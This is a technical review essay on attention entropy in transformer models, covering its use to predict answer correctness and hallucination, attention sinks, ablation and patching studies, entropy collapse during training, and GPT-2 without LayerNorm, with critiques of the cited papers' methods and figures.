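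Transfer between datasets is the best evidence that Head Entropy detects something general. A classifier that had only learned which TriviaQA subjects are easy should do little better than chance on medical questions. But cues such as length and formatting failures can also carry over between datasets, and the shared answer format makes this more likely. Head Entropy transferred much better in the Qwen models (about 0.80) than in the Llama models (0.68). This is consistent with the classifier using the length of the thinking as a cue, since the Llama models didn't produce any thinking, but the two families differ in many other ways.

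The paper also treats MedMCQA's official test questions as a shift in distribution, because Head Entropy did better on questions held out from the training split. For Llama 3.2 3B, its AUROC rose from 0.72 on the official test questions to 0.79 on the held-out ones. The AUROC for the average probability that the model gave its own output tokens also rose, from 0.68 to 0.74. This baseline involves no training, so it can't benefit from a closer match to training data. Most of Head Entropy's improvement probably comes from the held-out questions being easier to judge.

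*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that a few special heads track correctness everywhere. It measures how far each head's attention is from an even spread, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A \,\Vert\, \text{uniform}) = \log N - H$$

One candidate predictor of correct answers is the gap between a head's Shannon entropy and its maximum for $N$ visible tokens. A sparse classifier trained on these gaps selected no single head on all four datasets, and none in all three models. The lack of a head common to all three models means little, since heads within a layer have no fixed order and head 5 in one model has no particular counterpart in another. The lack of one common to all four datasets is more informative, but a sparse classifier tends to choose arbitrarily between heads that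 carry the same information, so different selections can hide a shared signal.

### What the question alone can reveal

Ostmeier and colleagues used nearly deterministic decoding, so a given model almost always gives the same answer to the same question. Whether that answer will be correct is therefore largely settled once the model has read the question, which is why entropy can predict correctness before the model has written any of the answer. The important question is whether the entropies reflect something about the model's knowledge or only features that make a question hard for any model.

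Question type, subject and length could all contribute. The AUROC from the question alone was 0.79 on TriviaQA and MedMCQA but only 0.60 on HotpotQA, where the supplied passages make up most of the text the method averages over.

The hidden-state baseline only partly controls for question type. Hidden states should also contain information about question type, so if that were the whole explanation, the baseline should have done about as well. But the baseline used the final layer, where Lad and colleagues found that probes for word meaning do worse than in the middle of the network. A probe on a middle layer would be a fairer comparison.

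A more direct test would use one model's entropies to predict another model's errors. If Llama's entropies predicted Qwen's errors as well as Qwen's own entropies did, the entropies would reflect how hard the questions are in general. If Qwen's own entropies did clearly better, they would have to contain information specific to Qwen. A measure of general difficulty could still be useful for sending hard questions to a stronger model, which is one of the applications Ostmeier and colleagues suggest.

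### Spread or sink?

Ostmeier and colleagues argue that, since entropy doesn't depend on the order of the tokens, information about where attention goes isn't necessary for predicting correctness. Attention sinks complicate this. When a sink receives a large share $s$ of a head's weight,

$$H^{(2)} \approx -2\log s$$

When a head puts most of its attention on a sink token, a fall in the sink's weight $s$ from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the 2-Rényi entropy from about 0.21 to 0.45, almost regardless of where the rest of the attention goes. Since the sink is usually the first token, the entropy in such heads mostly measures how much attention goes to a known position, so it does carry information about location.

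Head Entropy could therefore be detecting which heads are active and which are inactive, with most of their attention on the sink. That might well differ between questions a model can answer and questions it can't, but it wouldn't show how widely the model spreads its attention over the content. Adding each head's sink weight as a separate feature, and computing entropy over the remaining tokens, would distinguish head activity from attention spread.

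### The argument from the softmax Jacobian

The paper also offers a reason why entropy might predict correctness. It concerns the Jacobian of the softmax, the matrix of derivatives that describes how each attention weight changes when each score changes. If $p$ is the vector of attention weights, the Jacobian is

$$J = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$$

When $J$ is large, a small change in the scores changes the attention pattern a lot. Ostmeier and colleagues claim that widely spread attention has a larger Jacobian, so training disrupts it more and tends to replace it with concentrated attention. On this view, if a pattern is still spread out when the model answers a question, training never settled it, and the answer is less likely to rest on something the model learned well. They call this a motivating explanation, not a formal guarantee.

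The first step fails for the measure of size that the paper names, the Schatten-2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For attention spread evenly over $n$ tokens, it equals

$$\lVert J \rVert_2 = \frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{n}$$

This is 0.5 for two tokens and about 0.1 for 100, so the norm falls while the entropy rises from 0.69 to 4.61. The claim does hold for the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries:

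$$\mathrm{tr}(J) = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2 = 1 - e^{-H^{(2)}}$$

The trace rises from 0.5 to 0.99 in the same example. Replacing the norm with the trace would repair this step.

A large Jacobian means that an update can change the attention pattern a lot, but it doesn't determine whether the change will concentrate the attention or spread it further. Ostmeier and colleagues report that entropy fell, as they had predicted, across checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo2-1B. But a growing attention sink could have caused this fall, as well as the similar one that Kim and colleagues found in OLMo 1B, so the result isn't specific evidence for the Jacobian argument.

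In *S³*, a study of reasoning models, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran fixed texts through checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B and found that all of the fall in attention entropy happened in roughly the first 2 per cent of training. A model presumably learns most of its facts later. If OLMo2-1B behaves similarly, the overall fall has little to do with how well the model has learned the facts behind a particular answer.

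Higher entropy raises the predicted chance of a correct answer for some heads and lowers it for others. If low entropy marked well-learned associations in every head, higher entropy should always lower that chance. Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't fully explain the difference between heads. The measured AUROCs don't depend on the theory, but without it there is less reason to expect the method to work on new models and tasks.

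### Where layer averages fall short

Averaging attention entropy over a layer's heads is much less reliable than using a trained combination. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) averaged the last token's attention entropy over heads in the first, middle and last blocks of three models. On HaluEval-QA, a set of questions paired with correct and hallucinated answers, entropy in the first block had an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941. On three other datasets, the best values for each model ranged from 0.489 to 0.774.

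Attention in the first block operates only on the token embeddings. Its entropy can depend on which tokens are present, their positions and which one comes last, but it can hardly reflect whether a claim is true. The high score on HaluEval-QA therefore probably comes from a difference in form between its correct and hallucinated answers. A researcher who had tested only that dataset might have concluded that attention entropy is an excellent way to detect false answers.

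*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* gives an example where average entropy does not show a difference between success and failure. The researchers trained small models on puzzles that require inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. They trained one version of each model on small grids and another on large grids. For the entropy analysis, they chose one small-grid task and one large-grid task that models from all three families solved after large-grid training but failed after small-grid training.

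The layer-by-layer entropy profiles of the successful and unsuccessful versions were nearly indistinguishable in Qwen3-1.7B, but differed greatly in an encoder-decoder model, which processes the input and output with separate stacks of layers. In the encoder-decoder model, entropy fell sharply from the middle layers onwards to about 1 nat after large-grid training, but stayed high through much of the network after small-grid training. The two models aren't directly comparable, because the encoder-decoder measurements were of attention from the output stack to the input stack, a kind of attention that Qwen3-1.7B doesn't have.

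Qwen3-1.7B is also one of the models in which Head Entropy reached 0.90 within a dataset. The two results are compatible because individual heads can change in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged. Two tasks chosen because of their outcomes can't show how often this happens. The study presents its curves only as a source of hypotheses.

### Small differences between reasoning models

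Ma and colleagues used attention entropy to compare whole models. Qwen3-4B comes in an ordinary version and a reasoning version, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Ma and colleagues split the difference between the two versions' weights into a part within the directions the ordinary model's weight matrices already use and a part outside them. Adding each part separately to the ordinary model gives two intermediate variants. The entropies are averages over the last four layers and seven mathematics datasets, while accuracy and length are averages over five datasets.

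| Variant | Attention entropy (nats) | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.873 | 54.1 | 8,280 |
| Ordinary model plus inside part | 0.886 | 58.6 | 8,891 |
| Ordinary model plus outside part | 0.861 | 70.2 | 15,071 |
| Reasoning model | 0.878 | 70.3 | 20,269 |

Entropy doesn't track accuracy here. The two best variants are almost equally accurate, but one has the lowest entropy of the four and the other has the second highest, above the ordinary model. Ma and colleagues associate higher entropy with less efficient reasoning, and say that the variant with the inside part has both the highest entropy and the longest reasoning traces. But according to their own averages, its responses are the second shortest.

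The paper also reports that this variant hallucinated most on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. But those results come from a different model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose four variants all had hallucination rates between 78.7 and 81.3 per cent.

On all seven datasets, entropy was lower in the outside-part variant than in the ordinary model, and higher in the inside-part variant. But the differences are tiny: the outside part lowers average entropy by 0.012 nats, while the same variant's entropy differs by 0.19 nats between two of the datasets. In a head that puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token and spreads the rest over 99 others, raising the first token's weight by about 0.002 would lower entropy by 0.012 nats. A shift this small may be a real by-product of training, but it is weak support for a theory about how the models reason.

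### Entropy as a difficulty signal in images

Cho and colleagues aim more narrowly to decide when step-by-step reasoning will help a model locate an object in an image. Their measure covers only the image tokens, and every image has the same number of tokens, so length can't explain their results.

They first showed that entropy was higher on examples where the model did badly without step-by-step reasoning. They then ran every example in a separate test set with and without step-by-step reasoning, and measured how much the reasoning improved the overlap between the predicted and true regions. The rank correlation between entropy and this improvement was 0.60. Entropy also predicted, with an AUROC of 0.87, whether reasoning would help at all.

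Object size explains little of the correlation. A large object could raise entropy because attention has to cover more of the image, but controlling for size reduced the correlation only slightly, to 0.57. Head Entropy still needs a similar control for length. Some of the correlation may come from a ceiling effect, however. If the model already locates an object almost perfectly, reasoning can't improve the result much and can easily make it worse. Entropy might therefore predict the benefit of reasoning mainly because it predicts when the model fails without reasoning.

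Cho and colleagues used a threshold on attention entropy to decide when a model should reason. The model reasoned on 35 per cent of examples and scored 64.0 on the test set, compared with 60.7 when it always reasoned and 58.0 when it never did. They also chose the layers and threshold using three other collections of images and questions. The layers overlapped with the original ones, the thresholds stayed between 6.00 and 6.21 nats, and every version scored higher than always or never reasoning. The method still fails when the model is confidently wrong, because attention can be just as concentrated on the wrong object.

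## What happens when entropy, norms or the selected heads are changed

Using attention entropy to predict errors requires only a correlation. Researchers often also claim that the heads or layers with extreme values perform a particular function, or that changing the values would change the model's behavior. These claims need different evidence. If low-entropy heads perform a particular function, removing them should damage that function more than removing other heads does. If entropy itself affects the function, raising or lowering it while holding as much else as possible constant should change how well the model performs the function.

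### Do the low-entropy heads matter most?

Gupta and colleagues compared entropy directly with the effects of intervening on heads. They studied the attention that moves information between table columns in TabPFN-2.5, which has 18 layers with three such heads each. They gave the model tables generated from known formulas. It had to predict $a \cdot b + c$ in the multiplication task and the square of the sum of 50 columns in the pairwise task.

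They intervened in two ways. Ablation removes one head's output and measures how far the prediction moves. Activation patching starts with a normal run, from which the researchers save every head's output. They then run the model on a corrupted table, in which they have shifted some of the columns, and repeat this run with one head's saved output copied in. The score is the share of the lost prediction that returns:

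$$\text{restoration} = \frac{\hat{y}_{\text{patched}} - \hat{y}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\hat{y}_{\text{clean}} - \hat{y}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the model predicts 4 from the clean table, 1 from the corrupted one and 2.5 after the patch, patching the head has restored half of the difference. Unlike ablation, which tests whether the prediction depends on the head, patching tests whether the head carries the information that differs between the two tables.

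The table gives each head's lowest normalised entropy and largest ablation effect, in standard deviations of the prediction, with the layer in brackets.

| Head | Multiplication: lowest entropy | Multiplication: largest effect | Pairwise: lowest entropy | Pairwise: largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 (layer 0) | 0.015 (layer 13) | 0.22 (layer 0) | 0.023 (layer 15) |
| 1 | 0.61 (layer 0) | 0.016 (layer 12) | 0.63 (layer 6) | 0.035 (layer 17) |
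| 2 | 0.21 (layer 6) | 0.076 (layer 0) | 0.21 (layer 6) | 0.074 (layer 16) |

In all six comparisons, the layer where a head's entropy is lowest differs from the layer where removing the head has the largest effect. Heads 0 and 2 have almost the same minimum entropy, yet Head 0 has the smallest peak effect of the three heads on both tasks. Low entropy therefore doesn't identify the heads whose removal affects the model most.

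Patching gives more support to entropy as a measure. On the multiplication task, Head 2 restored the most at layer 6, where its entropy was lowest. But Head 0 restored just as much at layer 13, and Head 1 restored nearly as much at layer 12, although its lowest reported entropy was 0.61. This counts against Gupta and colleagues' claim that selective attention is necessary for a head to matter.

The pairwise results are harder to interpret. Copying in the clean output of Head 2 at layer 13 moved the prediction further from the clean one, by 18.5 per cent of the original difference. Gupta and colleagues treat a large change in either direction as a sign that the layer is active, and point out that Head 2's entropy is also fairly low there, at 0.31. But Head 2's entropy is lowest at layer 6, and its ablation effect is largest at layer 16. With several indicators and many layers, it is easy to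 find a layer where two indicators agree.

They also patched the whole residual stream at a single layer, which restored about 100 per cent of the prediction whichever layer they chose. If the patch covers the entire stream, full restoration is guaranteed, because every later layer receives exactly what it received in the clean run. They, however, interpret the result as evidence of a highly distributed representation.

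### Where fine-tuning changes attention

A large change in attention might identify important components better than low entropy does. Li, Sen and colleagues tested this in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), using four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on sentiment classification, question answering or translation, with two datasets for each task.

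To measure the change in attention, they ran the same texts through the original and fine-tuned models. For each head and query token, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of attention weights:

$$D_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^{\text{orig}}_{ij} \log \frac{A^{\text{orig}}_{ij}}{A^{\text{tuned}}_{ij}}$$

Averaging the divergence over tokens, texts and heads then gave one number per layer. The divergence is large if a head moves its attention weight from one word to another, even though its entropy stays the same.

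To find the components that matter, they used edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection through which one component's output reaches a later component's input. They ran the fine-tuned model on each text and on a corrupted version with the informative words masked, and recorded how much the contribution along each edge changed. They then computed the gradient of the task score with respect to the receiving component's input, which gives the score's sensitivity to small changes in that input. Multiplying the two estimates what would happen if the corrupted contribution replaced the original:

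$$S_{u \to v} = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L} \cdot \Delta a_v\big]\Big|$$

Here $u$ is the sending component, $v$ the receiving one, $a_v$ its input and $\mathcal{L}$ the task score. The method estimates the effects of all the edges together, which takes much less compute than patching them one by one. But it assumes that the effect of a change is proportional to its size.

Li and colleagues kept the 400 edges with the highest scores and tested them by actually making the replacement. Performance fell by 79 to 86 per cent, compared with 44 to 67 per cent for 400 random edges. The scores therefore contain information about importance, although replacing random edges also lowers performance substantially.

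The important edges were concentrated in a few layers, while the changes in attention were more widely spread. Li and colleagues summarise each distribution over layers by its normalised entropy, where 1 means an even spread across all layers. This is different from attention entropy, which describes how a head distributes its attention. The normalised entropy was between 0.40 and 0.74 for edge importance and substantially higher for attention change. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the ones with the most important edges.

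Part of this contrast comes from the method. A layer with many edges just below the top 400 gets an importance of zero, but there is no comparable cut-off for changes in attention. The two measures also differ because edge attribution finds what the fine-tuned model uses, including abilities it had before fine-tuning, so a head can be essential for translation without having changed.

The size of a change in attention is therefore a poor way to locate important components, but the changes might still contribute to the new skill. One could test this by restoring the original weights in the most changed layers and checking whether the skill disappears. Li and colleagues ran a comparable test on the components they found through edge attribution. When they froze the components that two tasks shared and fine-tuned the rest on one task, the model lost less of its performance on the other task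 than it would have without the freezing.

### The attention-as-explanation dispute

In related work, researchers had already debated whether attention weights explain a text classifier's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) found only a weak correlation between the attention a word receives and its importance, measured by gradients or by deleting the word. They also questioned whether the weights were unique, since quite different weights might work equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that gradients and deletion aren't the ground truth, so a weak correlation doesn't rule out attention as an explanation.

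*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) revisited both papers' experiments on replacing a model's attention weights. According to this paper, replacing a trained model's attention weights with very different ones greatly reduced its accuracy, but a new model trained to have different weights was about as accurate as the original. If so, a trained model depends on its particular attention pattern even though the task can be done with another. Changing the weights can therefore change the function the model computes, but the weights don't reveal what that function is.

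Meister and colleagues then tested whether concentrated attention makes the important words easier to identify. They trained classifiers with sparsemax, a replacement for softmax that can set attention weights to exactly zero, and with a variant whose sparsity they could adjust. Importance remained spread over many input words even when attention was sparse. On film reviews, the correlation between attention and word importance fell as attention became sparser.

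(They also claim that importance spread out further as sparsity increased. But they report a negative correlation between the sparsity setting and the entropy of importance, and by their own definition a higher setting means sparser attention. Importance would then have become more concentrated, not less.)

One reason for the mismatch is that attention operates on internal vectors, which already combine information from several words. In a transformer trained on short film reviews, the normalised entropy of the input words' influence on a single vector was 0.73. In a 20-word sentence, influence spread evenly over about nine words would give the same value. A head with zero attention entropy attends to a single position, but it could still copy information from about nine words.

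Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the weight to 0.08. The head seemed to respond to a mismatch between places, but the pattern looks like an attention sink, and neither the head's entropy nor the attended word would show the difference.

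### One head with several jobs

Luger and colleagues used HeadVis, a tool for examining a head's behaviour across a wide range of text, on a head that an earlier study had identified as helping the model track the width of a line. They found three apparently unrelated behaviours: the head attends from one newline to a previous one, from the second part of a long word to the first ("ability" to "interpret"), and from the last three digits of a year to the first digit ("776" to "1"). The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours.

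If the head concentrates its weight on one earlier token in each case, its entropy will be nearly the same in all three. Ablation, too, can only reveal what a head does on the inputs a researcher tests. Removing this head while the model wraps text would suggest that it tracks line width, while removing it on a history text might suggest that it joins the parts of a date. TabPFN's Head 2 may be a similar case, since its largest ablation effect moved from layer 0 to layer 16 when the task changed.

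A correct label for a head can still be incomplete. The year behaviour appeared to cover every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Another head, known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, seemed to have a single, broader function, retrieving whatever content the model had marked as relevant, though Luger and colleagues call this their best guess. They also haven't split the line-width head into three separate heads that together reproduce its output, which would be a stronger test of whether it has three functions.

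### Forcing entropy down

Removing a head changes far more than its entropy. A more direct intervention multiplies all the head's scores by a constant $c$ before the softmax, so that $A_{ij} \propto \exp(c\,s_{ij})$. Differentiating the entropy gives

$$\frac{dH_i}{dc} = -c\,\mathrm{Var}_{A}(s_{ij})$$

where the variance is weighted by attention. Raising $c$ therefore always lowers entropy, unless all the scores are equal. It also changes what the head copies, so even this intervention doesn't isolate entropy from everything else.

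In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) noticed that average attention entropy often fell almost to zero when training became unstable, and called this drop entropy collapse. To test whether the link was causal, they multiplied an image transformer's attention scores by ten partway through training. When they did this at epoch 10, entropy dropped to near zero and training became unstable. Entropy fell less when they did it at epoch 50, and the model recovered, though it ended up less accurate than a model they had left alone.

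This is good evidence that suddenly increasing the scale of the scores can destabilise training, but weaker evidence that low entropy is the cause. Multiplying the scores by ten also makes the attention weights more sensitive to small changes in the queries and keys. Zhai and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss and found that only the early intervention raised the curvature past the threshold at which training becomes unstable.

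They also proved a lower bound on entropy. For $T$ tokens,

$$H_i \ge \log\big(1 + (T-1)\beta\big) + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{T(T-1)}\,\beta}{1+(T-1)\beta}, \qquad \beta = e^{-\sigma\sqrt{T/(T-1)}}$$

where $\sigma$ combines the size of the query and key weights with the size of the inputs. For 100 tokens, the minimum is 4.61 nats when $\sigma$ is 0, 2.48 when it is 5 and 0.05 when it is 10. Large weights therefore make collapse possible, but the bound doesn't imply that it will happen.

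The proposed remedy, σReparam, controls each weight matrix's largest singular value (the most it can stretch any vector) through a single learned number. Training diverged in seven of eight settings without σReparam and converged in all eight with it. But σReparam was applied to every linear layer, and layer normalisation was removed at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to entropy alone.

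Other methods, some of them older, target the attention scores. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) lists several, including normalising queries and keys, capping the scores and clipping the weights that produce them. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, give the best evidence that the problem starts in the weights. They studied GPT-2 models whose training collapsed because of rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic. At each step, they removed the part of the update along the three leading directions of the query and key weights, then rescaled the rest to the update's original size. The largest singular value of the query weights stayed between 11 and 15, and none of the four runs collapsed. When they removed an equal amount from other directions, the largest singular value reached 237 to 491 and two of the four runs collapsed.

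In these models, runaway growth in the query and key weights drives the early stage of the failure, and extreme attention scores are a later sign. Normalising queries and keys once the scores crossed a threshold kept training stable, so the scores still matter. With a change made only inside the softmax, training failed at the same point. These failures came from low precision, so other cases of entropy collapse may have different causes.

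Attention entropy is also harder to use as a warning during a large training run than to measure on a single text, because FlashAttention, the usual fast implementation of attention, never stores the full attention matrix. In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore monitored updates to the query and key weights instead. In one run with injected errors, these updates became abnormal about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise.

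### When lower entropy helps

A penalty on high entropy can improve a language model. *Regularizing the Entropy Landscape of Self-Attention* adds such a penalty for each head during training, with a learned strength. The penalty applies only to excess entropy, so it does not push already selective heads to concentrate further. Perplexity in GPT-2-type models fell by up to 20 per cent, equivalent to a fall in loss of about 0.22 nats. Entropy fell in the early layers, the most diffuse heads disappeared, and the heads became less alike.

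The result is evidence that penalising attention entropy during training changes how well a model predicts text. However, every parameter in the model can adapt to the penalty, so the gain may come from another change that the penalty encourages. Some of the fall in entropy may also come from stronger attention sinks. Penalising only the entropy of the attention weights outside the sink would remove the incentive to strengthen it.

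In other settings, higher entropy accompanies better performance. *TQL* (2026) trained transformers to estimate future rewards in reinforcement learning, where entropy collapse came with a drop in performance. Three existing methods for stabilising training raised both entropy and performance above those of an ordinary transformer. The two findings are compatible if heads can be either too diffuse or too concentrated. In that case, a researcher would need to know the useful range for each head to judge whether its entropy is too high or too low.

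### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

The norm is harder to manipulate, because normalisation removes a vector's length before the next sublayer receives it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed this step from trained GPT-2 models. LayerNorm, GPT-2's form of normalisation, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed number, its average over tokens at that point in the network. Replacing every LayerNorm at once broke the models, so they replaced them one at a time and fine-tuned in between. GPT-2 XL needed 800 steps in total.

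The table gives the average loss on OpenWebText (the fine-tuning data) and on the Pile. The filtered version of the Pile leaves out sequences with tokens that don't occur in OpenWebText, such as control characters.

| GPT-2 XL | OpenWebText | Filtered Pile | Full Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.557 | 2.374 | 2.444 |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 2.480 | 2.382 | 2.467 |
| Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | 2.505 | 2.399 | 130.220 |

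Removing LayerNorm raised the loss by 0.025 nats (the paper rounds this to 0.03) on both OpenWebText and the filtered Pile, compared with the best model that kept it. This is an increase in perplexity of about 2.6 per cent. The huge loss on the full Pile comes from a tiny share of sequences, since the median loss rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. LayerNorm therefore contributes little on ordinary text but may protect the model from failing on unusual inputs.

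Heimersheim and Turner's explanation of norm growth, which relies on normalisation to make old features fade, can still hold when the divisors are fixed (Heimersheim also co-wrote the removal study). Each replaced LayerNorm has its own divisor, taken from the average length of the stream at that depth, so the divisors grow along with the stream and old features fade as they did before. The model has lost only the adjustment for each token, so a token whose stream is twice as long as average now gives the next sublayer an input twice as large.

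The experiment therefore counts against explanations that need normalisation to adjust to each token while the model is running, at least for GPT-2 on ordinary text. Training with LayerNorm may still have caused the growth, because the models learned their weights with it in place and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning would probably not replace most of what they had learned. A better test would be to train otherwise identical models from scratch with and without normalisation and compare how their norms grow.

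In the original GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm jumped from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3. Without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500 throughout, yet the share of heads with a sink on that token fell only from 55 to 45 per cent. Most of the sinks therefore don't require an exceptionally long vector. Ablating the BOS token's massive activation couldn't show this, because it changed both the vector's length and its direction. The procedure for removing LayerNorm penalized differences in norm between tokens, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change without the penalty. Fine-tuning may have given the model a new way to form sinks, so the long vector could still contribute to them in the original.

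LayerNorm also complicates the study of individual heads, because removing a head's output changes the length of the residual stream and so rescales everything else in it. A common estimate of each head's direct effect on the output ignores this rescaling. In GPT-2 Small, its error was 49 per cent of the average effect with LayerNorm and zero without it. Attribution patching, the approach behind the edge scores of Li and colleagues, was no more accurate without LayerNorm, so its errors must come mainly from other parts of the network.

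The norm has a demonstrable function at the final LayerNorm. A few neurons in the last MLP, called confidence neurons, write long vectors that change all the vocabulary scores by about the same amount. An equal change to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the vectors also increase the stream's norm, so LayerNorm shrinks the differences between scores. Suppose two tokens' scores differ by 4 and the stream has norm 100. If a neuron adds a vector of length 75 at right angles to the stream, the norm rises to 125 and the difference falls to 3.2. If those are the only two candidates, the higher-scoring token's probability drops from 98.2 to 96.1 per cent.

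Baroni and colleagues tested three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium by fixing each one at its average activation. This increased the original model's loss but had no effect once they removed LayerNorm. The model without LayerNorm was also more confident, with an average output entropy of 2.53 nats compared with 2.86 for the original, though they suspect the neurons account for only part of the difference. Changing the norm at the end of the network can therefore change the model's confidence in its next token. This mechanism depends on the final normalisation, so it can't explain why norms grow in the middle layers.
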